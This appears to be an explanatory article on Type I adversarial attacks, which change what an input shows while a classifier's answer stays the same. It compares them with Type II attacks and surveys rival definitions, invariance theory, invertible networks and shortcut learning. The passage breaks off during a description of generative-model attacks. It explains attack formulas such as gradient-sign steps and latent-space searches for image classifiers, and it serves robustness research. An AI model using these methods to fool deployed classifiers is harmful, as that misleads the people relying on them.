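# Type I adversarial attacks, which change an input's appearance but not the model's answer

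## What Type I and Type II attacks each change and keep fixed

An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input so that a machine-learning model and the people who rely on it disagree about it. Most research deals with Type II attacks, in which the attacker alters an input, such as a photograph, so slightly that nobody notices, but the model's correct answer becomes wrong. In a Type I attack, the attacker changes the input so much, or in such a meaningful way, that a person would call it something else or could make nothing of it, but the model still gives the answer that was right for the original. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced both names. Other researchers have since applied "Type I" to inputs that meet rather different conditions.

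### The classifier and the standard attack

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image's pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable label. Many experiments use MNIST, a collection of grey 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, labelled 0 to 9. An ordinary digit classifier has no label for "none of these", so it returns a digit for any image, including television static.

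The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit a given label. It is close to zero when the model gives that label nearly all the probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, which are the numbers inside the network, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the pixels.

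Computing a gradient exactly requires access to the model's weights. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the trained network, including its weights and training data, and black-box when the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

Pixel distance measures how far an altered image is from the original, and it has three common versions. The $\ell_0$ distance counts the changed pixels, the $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The same alteration can be small by one measure and large by another. Turning one white pixel black is a tiny change by $\ell_0$ and the largest possible change by $\ell_\infty$. Brightening every pixel by one grey level is the largest possible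 change by $\ell_0$ and a tiny one by $\ell_\infty$.

Face recognition systems have to handle new people, so they compare photographs instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the system treats two photographs as the same person when their embeddings are close enough. For FaceNet, a recogniser that Tang and colleagues attacked, the cut-off distance is 1.242. "The same answer" then means an embedding within that distance of the original's, so the output can still change somewhat.

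The simplest version of the standard attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, whichever way raises the loss. In the best-known example, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

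Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small steps can have a large effect because the changes to individual pixels add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a step of 0.25 shifts the score by 196 times the average weight size. They tested this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the error rate rose to 99%, on images that people could still read easily.

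### Two definitions and four cases

To define both attacks, Tang and colleagues use two functions. The model under attack is $f_1$. The other, $f_2$, is the reference judge, whoever or whatever decides what an input really shows; the papers call it the oracle, and usually it stands for a group of human annotators. The pairing is older than the Type I attack: Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, had already compared a predictor $f_1$ with an oracle $f_2$ "like human eyes". Both attacks start from an input $x$ on which model and judge agree, and produce a new input $x'$:

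$$\text{Type II:} \quad f_1(x') \neq f_1(x), \quad f_2(x') = f_2(x)$$

$$\text{Type I:} \quad f_1(x') = f_1(x), \quad f_2(x') \neq f_2(x)$$

One example uses a digit classifier with 98.64% accuracy on test images and an image of a "3" that it labels correctly. A Type II attack changes the image slightly, so that the classifier labels it "8" even though people still see a "3". A Type I attack turns the image into an actual "8", but the classifier still labels it "3".

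Every input has two labels, one from the model and one from the judge. Most confusion about Type I attacks comes from mixing up the two. A change to the input can alter both labels, only the model's, only the judge's, or neither.

| Model's answer | True label (the judge's) | Name | Example, starting from a "3" that the model labels "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Desired stability | A slightly thicker "3", still labelled "3" |
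| Different | Same | Type II attack | A "3" with faint noise, labelled "8" |
| Same | Different | Type I attack | A real "8", still labelled "3" |
| Different | Different | Correct response to a real change | A real "8", labelled "8" |

The name "correct response" is not always accurate, because the true label and the model's answer can both change and the model can still be wrong. With ten possible labels, for example, a "3" could become an "8" and the model could answer "5". Neither of the two definitions covers this error. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) covers it by counting an input as a standard adversarial example whenever the model's new answer differs from its old one and is wrong. This case cannot arise with only two labels.

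Type I attacks exploit models that are too stable because they don't use some of the properties that the judge uses. Type II attacks exploit the opposite fault, where a model is too sensitive because it uses properties that the judge ignores.

### The statistical names, and where they mislead

In statistics, a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. Tang and colleagues apply these terms to attacks by treating the original class as positive. If the attack starts from a "3", then "3" is positive and every other digit is negative. The attack is Type II if it produces a real "3" that the model labels "8" (a false negative), and Type I if it produces an "8" that the model labels "3" (a false positive).

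Resistance to Type II attacks can be worthless on its own. A classifier that answers "3" to every image resists every Type II attack, because no change to a "3" can alter its answer, but it is useless because its false-positive rate is as high as it can be. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) discuss the same extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They conclude that any trade-off between accuracy and robustness should be described with at least three quantities, which are accuracy, sensitivity and invariance (how much the input can change without changing the output).

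They also give a less silly example, a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to pure black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. Most small disturbances vanish in the rounding, so the classifier resists the standard attack well. But grey strokes just on the background's side of the threshold vanish too. A "1" and a "4" that look quite different to a person can round to the same black-and-white picture, so the network behind the rounding step cannot tell them apart.

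The names Type I and Type II fit less well when a task has more than two classes. An "8" that the model labels "3" is a false positive for the class "3" and a false negative for the class "8". One could therefore object that Type I attacks are nothing new, since adding noise to a clean "8" by a standard Type II method until the classifier answers "3" also produces an "8" labelled "3". Tang and colleagues reply that this procedure starts from a correctly labelled "8", whereas their definition starts from the "3". Jacobsen and colleagues made the more general point in 2018 that, if the size of the change has no limit, the same image can fit both descriptions, depending on which original it is compared with. Compared with a clean "8", the noisy "8" has the same label from the judge but a different answer from the classifier, so it is a Type II example. Compared with a clean "3", it has the same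 answer from the classifier but a different label from the judge, so it is a Type I example. The type therefore belongs to the pair of images, and a misclassified image with no known original has no type. This settles the objection as a matter of definition, but anyone who only has to deal with the wrong answer faces the same error either way. The distinction is useful when asking which changes the model fails to register, or which defence would help.

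The word "positive" can also cause confusion in tasks that already have a positive class. In malware detection, as Yuan and colleagues use the terms, a harmless program flagged as malware is a false positive, and malware that the detector misses is a false negative. Suppose an attacker turns a harmless program into working malware and the detector still classifies it as harmless. This is a Type I attack by the definition of Tang and colleagues, because the true class has changed but the detector's output has not. Yet the detector's mistake is a false negative, which is a Type II error. It is therefore safer to classify an attack by what changed and what stayed fixed than by the statistical name of the error.

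### Rival definitions

Tang and colleagues' definition of a Type I attack requires the judge's label to change and does not include a measure of distance. Because human judges are slow and expensive, several papers instead measure the distance between the original and altered inputs.

Tang and colleagues were the first to do this, in a variant for generative models, which turn a list of numbers (a latent vector) into an image. The variant requires only that the new latent vector be at least a set distance from the old one and that the classifier give both resulting images the same label. They describe this as a special case of their definition in which the judge is a naive distance-based classifier. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020) then made distance part of the main definition in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*. They attack a model that reconstructs its input image instead of labelling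 it, and the attack must move the input further than a threshold without changing the reconstruction. In one example, the model receives meaningless noise and reconstructs a clean "1".

For ordinary recognition and classification, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations*, who wanted to make stored photographs unreadable to people and still usable by a recogniser, state the Type I attack as an optimisation problem:

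$$\max_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, swap the goal and the constraint. They look for the image with the lowest loss for the original label among all images at least a distance $\delta$ away, and search for it by stepping against the gradient where the standard attack steps along it:

$$\min_{x'} J(x', y_{\text{true}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \geq \delta$$

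In neither formula does the judge appear.

A second line of work still uses a judge to decide the true label but does not require the change to be large. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) defined an invariance-based adversarial example as an input, at any distance from the original, whose true label changes while the model's output does not. The output can be the final label or, more strictly, the full set of scores or the activity of a layer inside the network. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) considers only the final label and requires the new input to lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. It also requires the new true label to be a real class, so an image that people cannot label does not count.

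The oldest and loosest category is the false-positive attack, which Yuan and colleagues distinguish from the false-negative attack. For images, they count a picture as false-positive if people cannot recognise it but the network assigns it to some class with high confidence. Their catalogue of methods lists only one such attack, from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). In one of that paper's experiments, an evolutionary algorithm started with pictures made of random pixels, mutated them at random and kept whichever scored highest for each class. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced pictures that look nothing like digits but that a digit network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

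| Source | What stays the same | What the new input must be to a person | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Model's answer | Something with a different label | No condition |
| Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) | Model's answer, scores or inner activity | Something with a different label | No condition |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Model's answer | A member of another real class | At most a set limit |
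| Sun and colleagues | Model's reconstruction | No condition | Above a threshold |
| Su and colleagues | Model's output | No condition | As large as possible |
| Nie and colleagues | Model's answer | No condition | At least a threshold |
| Yuan and colleagues (false-positive attack) | Nothing: there need be no original | Unrecognisable | No condition |

Replacing the judge with a distance works reasonably well for Type II attacks, because if every pixel has changed only very slightly, the image almost certainly still shows what it showed before. But a large change in pixels doesn't mean that the image shows something different. Shifting a handwritten "3" a few pixels to the left changes a large share of the pixels along its strokes, yet it is still the same "3". Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with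 different ones would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Two altered photographs from the same paper show the problem with defining Type I attacks by distance alone. In one, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, which moves the photograph an $\ell_2$ distance of 19. In the other, random noise of exactly the same size is spread over the whole picture, and the goldfinch is still there. If a model classified both as "goldfinch", a distance-only definition would treat them as equally good Type I examples. By the definition of Tang and colleagues, only the pineapple photograph would be an attack, because "goldfinch" is still the correct label for the noisy one.

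The same thing happens in the experiments of Nie and colleagues. They vary the size of the change from 8 to 80, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. At 16 the image's details have begun to degrade but its main contours are still recognisable, and the picture is not properly blurred until 40. Below 16 the attack succeeds almost every time. But if a person and the model can both still identify the subject, the model has not been fooled, and the result belongs under desired stability. Nie and colleagues write that the difference should be large enough to be significant, but their formula leaves $\delta$ open, and their success rates include the small changes.

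The definitions disagree in the opposite way when a small change alters the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues turn a "3" into a "5" by altering 20 of its 784 pixels, under 3% of the image, and some models still answer "3". This is a Type I attack by the judge's standard and an invariance-based example by theirs, but it is neither under a rule that requires many changed pixels. Because a changed pixel can go from ink to blank paper, the same "5" can be close to the original in $\ell_0$ and about as far away as possible in $\ell_\infty$.

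The static image that reconstructs as a "1" meets every definition based only on distance. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such images because people can't label them. Tang and colleagues' definition is less clear. Its two-class form would include static as "not a 1", but when they scored their face experiment, they required the new picture to be a face. There is a fair case for treating static separately, because all ten of a digit classifier's possible answers are wrong for it. The mistake therefore gives much less of a clue to which difference between digits the model has overlooked than labelling an "8" as a "3" does.

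The pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved fit the Type I definition least well. They were not made from an original input, so the condition $f_1(x') = f_1(x)$ has no $x$ to refer to. One could choose an $x$ afterwards, such as any real "3" for a piece of static labelled "3", but then every confident mistake would count as a Type I attack. Tang and colleagues name this work as the only earlier treatment of Type I error and criticize it for relying on small variations, but that criticism is hard to reconcile with pictures that evolved from random noise.

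Their own definition has a related weakness, which Tramèr and colleagues give as the reason for their distance limit. Without a limit, the attacker can search ordinary test images for an "8" that the classifier already labels "3". That image and any correctly labelled "3" meet the definition, even though the attacker has altered nothing. A classifier with 98.64% accuracy misclassifies about 136 of 10,000 test images. A Type I attack must therefore involve more than ordinary test error. The attacker has control, choosing the starting image and following a procedure to turn it into an input that the model fails to tell apart from the original. A short distance between the two makes the result more striking, because it shows how little has to change, but the attack still counts if the distance is long.

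The label "Type I" covers different kinds of claims. A computer can quickly check that the pixel distance is large, but checking that the true label has changed requires asking people what they see.

### What "preserves the true label" can mean

Under the definition of Tang and colleagues, a Type I attack changes the input's true label. Such attacks are sometimes loosely described as preserving the true label, which, taken literally, contradicts this definition. The confusion comes partly from notation. Nie and colleagues write the model's unchanged answer as $f(X^{adv}) = y_{\text{true}}$, where $y_{\text{true}}$ is the correct label of the original image. They call an altered image "correctly classified" when the model returns that label, so a higher rate of correct classification in their results means a more successful attack. If the original image showed a dog and the altered one is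 an unreadable blur, "dog" is correct only for the original.

In a Type I attack, the model still reports the original label, whatever the new input shows. When a "3" is turned into an "8", for example, the true label becomes "8" but the model still answers "3". In a Type II attack, people give the altered image the same label as before, and only the model's answer changes.

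## Theory: why a model can miss a change that matters

Both kinds of attack work against a classifier small enough to calculate by hand. Let the input be two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and let the classifier answer "yes" when the following score is positive and "no" when it is negative:

$$s(a, b) = 2a + b - 2$$

At the point (1, 1) the score is 1, so the answer is "yes". The gradient of the score is (2, 1) everywhere, with length $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Moving directly against the gradient lowers the score by about 2.24 per unit of distance, so the score reaches zero after a distance of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, at the point (0.6, 0.8). Going any further flips the answer. If the judge's label stays the same over a step just long enough to flip the answer, that step is a Type II attack.

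A step along (1, −2) adds 2 to the score through $a$ and subtracts 2 through $b$. Ten such steps from (1, 1) lead to (11, −19), more than 22 units away, and leave the score at exactly 1. Whether this is a Type I attack depends on the judge. If the judge says "yes" whenever $b$ is positive, judge and classifier agree at (1, 1), but one step later, at (2, −1), the judge says "no" and the classifier still answers "yes". A judge who used the classifier's own rule would agree with it at any distance.

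### Counting the free directions

The line through (1, 1) in the direction (1, −2) is a level set, meaning all the inputs to which the classifier gives the same score. Here there are two input numbers and one output number, which leaves one free direction. The same count works for much larger models. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels consists of 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers. Suppose a face recogniser turns it into an embedding of 512 numbers. For a very small change to the image, keeping each of the 512 outputs fixed imposes one linear equation on the change. At least 37,632 − 512 = 37,120 independent directions satisfy all of these equations. (Recognisers that scale every embedding to length 1 leave one more.)

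The count of free directions, those that leave the model's output unchanged, applies only near a given input. A neural network's level sets curve, so an attacker who keeps moving in a straight line will drift off the level set, and algorithms that follow level sets have to recompute the free directions as they go. Pixel values also have upper and lower limits, so an attacker can't move in any direction indefinitely.

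An attacker who only needs to preserve the label has more room still, because the scores can change as long as the same class stays ahead. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where their scores are equal. This is a single equation, so the boundary has one dimension fewer than the space of images. It can also be very close to a given image. They took 100 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that reached a boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on. With a normally trained network, about the first 50 changes were too small to see. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the network gives only ten scores, so the same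 photograph also has more than 3,000 directions in which its scores don't change.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses the same algorithm to find both adversarial examples and large image changes that barely affect a single unit inside a network. To find the large changes, the algorithm moves the image as far as possible from a reference while holding the unit's activation nearly constant. The search for adversarial examples swaps the objective and the constraint, changing the activation as much as possible while keeping the image close to the reference.

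A free direction is a fault only if the judge's label changes along it, and counting dimensions doesn't show whether it does. The count depends only on the sizes of the input and output, so it would be the same for a perfect face recogniser, which should return the same embedding whatever wallpaper is behind the person.

### Missing and unnecessary features

Tang and colleagues call a property that only the judge uses a missing feature, and one that only the model uses an unnecessary feature. In their example, each input is three numbers. The judge uses the first and second, while the trained classifier uses the first and third and still labels every training sample correctly. Changing the third number can flip the classifier's answer without the judge noticing any difference, which is a Type II attack. Changing the second can flip the judge's answer but not the classifier's, which is a Type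 I attack.

The classifier can do this without making errors on the training samples because, in those samples, the third number can replace the second. If the two always rise and fall together, we can't tell from any amount of such data which one the judge uses.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a defence against one type of attack may do nothing against the other, which follows from the example. They also suggest that removing unnecessary features could make Type I attacks easier. The example doesn't support this, since a classifier that stops using the third number is no less sensitive to the second than it was before. It could happen if the features overlap, as Tang and colleagues say they do in real tasks, because making a model less responsive to an unnecessary feature may then also make it less responsive to a needed one. Tramèr and colleagues prove a trade-off of this kind, which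 is relevant to the tests with human observers.

### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task in which each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres and the classifier must identify which one. The true label is indisputable because it depends only on the point's distance from the centre. For spheres in 100-dimensional space, a perfect classifier has 99 directions at every point in which a small change doesn't affect its output. All of these changes are harmless because they move the point around the same sphere, so its true label doesn't change either.

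One of the networks they studied multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, squares the results, adds them up, multiplies the sum by a number $w$ and adds a negative constant $b$. Any matrix can be split into a rotation, a stretch along each axis by a factor $s_i$, and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't affect the sum of squares, so dividing the score by $-b$ gives

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{w s_i^2}{-b}$$

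where $z$ is the input in rotated coordinates. A matrix with fewer rows than the input has dimensions cannot stretch along every axis. Some of the $\alpha_i$ are then zero, and the network ignores those coordinates completely.

Tang and colleagues trained such a network with 90 hidden units (the rows of $W$) on spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 0.8 and 1.0. After 64 million training samples, it misclassified fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the 100,000 test points, although its output did not depend on ten of the coordinates.

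A rule can ignore ten of the 100 coordinates and still classify almost every random point correctly. Consider a rule that adds up the squares of the first 90 coordinates and answers "outer" when the total exceeds 0.64. On the inner sphere, all 100 squares add up to 0.64, so the rule is never wrong there. On the outer sphere they add up to 1, and the first 90 contribute 0.9 on average. The rule is wrong about an outer point only if the ten ignored squares add up to at least 0.36, which happens for about eight random points in a million.

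An attacker can build one of these rare points on purpose. Starting from a point on the inner sphere, Tang and colleagues keep the first ninety coordinates and set each of the other ten to $\sqrt{(1 - 0.8^2)/10}$, or about 0.190. The network's score can't change. But the new point lies exactly on the outer sphere only if the ten ignored coordinates were zero to begin with. For a typical inner point, the first ninety squares add up to 0.576, and the printed formula adds 0.36, which gives a radius of 0.967. To reach the outer sphere, the ten new squares must supply whatever the first ninety leave over from 1:

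$$z'_{91} = \dots = z'_{100} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \sum_{i=1}^{90} z_i^2}{10}}$$

For the typical point, this is about 0.206. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the network's output doesn't depend on the ten coordinates.

Gilmer and colleagues show that this kind of network is free of errors only if every $\alpha_i$ lies within a range that excludes zero, and here ten of them are zero. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Tang and colleagues, who cite that work, that a Type II example is hard to generate for this network. One can start at a typical outer point and move along the outer sphere, shifting length from the first ninety coordinates into the last ten. The true label stays "outer", but the answer flips once the sum of the first ninety squares falls below the cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.64, this takes a move of about 0.32, while two random points on that sphere are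 about 1.4 apart. The same ten coordinates therefore allow both attacks. This fits the earlier point that the type belongs to a pair of inputs, but it also means that the spheres separate the two faults less cleanly than the three-number example does.

Networks that are wide enough can have the same problem. Gilmer and colleagues also trained an ordinary network, with two layers of 1,000 units, to tell apart points on two 500-dimensional spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Yet in directions that an attack algorithm found, the network confidently assigned points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere. They also estimate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a model could ignore 62% of its input and be wrong only once in $10^{14}$ cases, too rarely for random testing to find the fault.

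### Holding the scores and swapping the rest

For photographs, no formula gives the ignored coordinates. Jacobsen and colleagues got around this in 2018 by building an invertible network, which turns an image of $d$ numbers into another list of $d$ numbers without losing information. A typical step splits the numbers into two halves, keeps the first half unchanged and adds a function of the first half to the second. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, however complicated the function is.

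The first few numbers in the final list, $z_s$, are the class scores, ten for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier uses only these. The rest, $z_n$, are called nuisance variables, and they play no part in the answer. The attack takes $z_s$ from one image and $z_n$ from another, joins them and runs the network backwards:

$$x' = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$$

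The resulting image has exactly the first image's scores, and so the same probability for every class, but on both MNIST and ImageNet it looked like the second image. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that almost any visible content can be combined with any set of scores. Their invertible network was a competitive classifier for its time, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, against 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. They found the same fault in ResNet-152, a larger standard network that is not invertible, by adjusting images step by step until their scores nearly matched another image's.

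This evidence consists of pictures, some with coloured artefacts, without labels from independent observers. A measurement on MNIST is more conclusive. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to identify the digit from the nuisance variables alone. Its test error was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the classifier that used the scores. The variables that the network left out of its decision were therefore enough to identify nearly every digit.

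So a model can retain information without using it. For this reason, a later result about language models doesn't rule out missing features, though it might seem to. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, a standard transformer language model almost surely gives any two different prompts different internal states at the last token, from which it predicts what comes next. The proof treats the difference between two prompts' states as a smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of picking, and gradient training doesn't move the weights into that set. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state.

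The theorem is consistent with the dimension count because prompts of limited length form a finite list, so each can have its own internal state. Images vary continuously, and a smooth map from 37,632 numbers to 512 must send many images to the same point. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accordingly treats language models as invertible only when the inputs are restricted. If the inputs are arbitrary, one built to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original. Even if every prompt has its own internal state, many prompts must lead to the same next word, because the vocabulary is far smaller than the number of prompts. The theorem also does not establish whether the model's answer depends on the part of the prompt that a reader would consider decisive.

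### Why the usual loss leaves evidence unused

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this failure largely to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. For one image, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Once that probability is close to 1, learning more features that indicate the same label can hardly reduce the loss.

They put this in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about one thing disappear when one learns another. With ten equally common digits, the label $y$ contains about 3.3 bits. Because the invertible network loses nothing, the information in the image splits exactly into two parts:

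$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s)$$

The last term is the information about the label that the nuisance variables add once the scores are known. After successful training, the scores determine the label on the training data, so this term is zero. The nuisance variables may still contain all 3.3 bits a second time, and cross-entropy doesn't penalise this duplication. It becomes a problem when someone alters the image so that the scores and the nuisance variables support different labels.

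The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds an opponent. A second network $D$ tries to read the label from the nuisance variables, and the main network learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{F} \max_{D} \; -\log F_y(z_s) + \log D_y(z_n)$$

Here $F_y$ and $D_y$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct label. Since the main network is invertible, it can't destroy the evidence it removes from $z_n$, so that evidence has to go into the scores. Another term in the loss encourages the two groups of variables to be statistically independent.

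Jacobsen and colleagues also offer a guarantee. They assume that training has removed all label information from the nuisance variables, that the attacker's changes put none back, and that the scores don't become more informative when combined with the nuisance variables. From this they conclude that the scores keep as much label information as the original images had. Their printed proof supports only the slightly weaker claim that the scores contain all the label information left in the altered images. The two claims agree only if altering the images doesn't reduce their label information.

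With the new loss, swapping nuisance variables on MNIST changed a digit's style but no longer its identity. Ordinary test error stayed about the same (0.38%), while the error of a classifier that read only the nuisance variables rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information and fixed the problem. But that classifier was still right 72% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. By a standard bound (Fano's inequality), the nuisance variables must have kept at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of label information, so the guarantee's first assumption didn't hold in the experiment.

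They also planted an easy clue in the training digits and took it away at test time. In one version, a single extra pixel gave away the label by its position. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. All the networks had training errors below 1%. Their errors on the altered test images were much higher:

| Planted clue | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, independence cross-entropy |
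|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvements, about 38 and 28 percentage points, compare the last column with the ResNet. On the same architecture, the new loss lowered the error by 22 and 14 points, but the network still misclassified about 35% of plain digits and 60% of digits on mismatched backgrounds, which people would read with little trouble. The method also requires an invertible network, because an ordinary one could defeat the opponent by discarding the evidence.

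### Which features a model ends up using

On this account, training with cross-entropy does not push a model to use more evidence than it needs to predict the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary training can even make a model rely more on a poor clue than on a perfect one. In the paper's task, the label is +1 or −1, and one coordinate of the input always equals it. Another coordinate, the shortcut, has the right sign in only 90% of the training examples but is ten times larger. The other 298 coordinates are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. On test examples where the shortcut had the right sign only 10% of the time, its accuracy fell below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

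When a linear rule fits all the data, gradient training on cross-entropy tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin (the score multiplied by the correct label) of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the large shortcut is enough for 90% of the examples, while the perfect coordinate needs a weight of 1. The model can then get the remaining 10% right by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut almost always has more influence than the perfect coordinate if the shortcut is large and reliable enough and there are enough noise coordinates.

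When the two coordinates agree, reversing only the perfect one changes the true label, but the shortcut outweighs it and the model's answer usually stays the same. This is a Type I attack, while reversing only the shortcut gives a Type II attack. The model gives the perfect coordinate some weight, but too little, so the coordinate is not strictly a missing feature. Real networks probably also underweight such features rather than ignore them completely.

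As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose losses that penalise margins for being too large as well as too small. In the linear task, if there are more examples than coordinates, a model that gives every example the same margin must be using only the perfect coordinate. The losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. But the argument holds only if the shortcut sometimes fails during training. The pixel that Jacobsen and colleagues planted never failed, so a model could give every example the same margin by using that pixel alone.

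A preference for simple features can also make a network miss a change that matters. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which networks could separate two classes using either a coordinate that needed one straight cut or one that needed several. The networks favoured the single cut even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin. Lai and Jin also conclude from their own analysis that adding layers eventually makes a network send distant inputs to the same output. That analysis mainly concerns linear networks that learn without labels, so it is weak evidence about trained classifiers.

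Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference for simple features into a quantitative prediction. They treat learning as compression, in which the best model is the one that needs the fewest bits to describe both itself and the errors it leaves. If describing a model takes $L$ bits and each training example costs another $D$ bits because its predictions are imperfect, the total for $N$ examples is $L + ND$. A complex feature is worth using once

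$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

For instance, if the complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.4 bits per example, the model should switch to it at 2,500 examples. With fewer examples, the model will lack it, however much the feature matters to people.

Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, which the network had to sort into those below and above 5. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Each image also had a small watermark, which was highly predictive but took many examples to learn because there were many patterns to memorise. The team varied the clues' reliability and the number of watermark patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and actual training-set sizes at which networks changed their main feature. With little data, networks favoured colour over shape. With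 more, they switched to shape, the feature a person would use. When the watermark was a better predictor than shape, adding still more data made them switch from shape to the watermark. Collecting more examples of the same kind can therefore lead a network to use a feature it had missed, and later to neglect that feature again.

The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features and that the learner switches abruptly from one model to the next. Marty and colleagues saw real networks shift gradually, mixing features near the switching point, and they point out that most real tasks offer many partly useful features that interact. The formula therefore predicts well when an experimenter has built known features into the data. For ordinary photographs, someone would first have to work out which features people use and how many bits a network needs to learn each one.

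## Experiments that turn one natural-looking image into another

Without knowing which features a model ignores, an attacker can still search for changes that leave its answer the same. The search must be limited to images that people can recognize, which rules out the simplest method, adjusting the pixels directly.

To turn a "4" into a "5", the attacker has to erase some strokes and draw others, so groups of neighbouring pixels must change together. A classifier's gradient gives each pixel its own direction without regard to strokes, and steps along it usually look like noise. Noise suits a Type II attack, where the picture should keep showing the same thing, but adding more and more of it to a "4" produces a noisy "4" and finally static. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), a study of digits that different people read differently, describes this problem in images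 from earlier work, which participants couldn't recognise and classified almost at random. To avoid this, the study used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps.

Tang and colleagues also used a generative model, of an older kind. Its decoder turns a latent vector $z$ into an image, and because the decoder has learned from real digits, a small change to $z$ usually gives a slightly different digit and not a noisy one. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels as usual, then carries it back one stage further, through the decoder:

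$$\nabla_z J = \left(\frac{\partial f_{\text{dec}}(z)}{\partial z}\right)^{\top} \nabla_x J$$

The matrix of derivatives describes how each latent number affects each pixel. Multiplying the pixel gradient by this matrix removes any part that the decoder cannot produce.

### The supervised autoencoder

A variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For each latent number, the encoder produces the mean and variance of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The decoder then reconstructs the image from a random draw. Tang and colleagues add a classifier, $f_2$, which reads the label from the same latent vector and plays the part of the reference judge during the search. They train the three networks together to minimise

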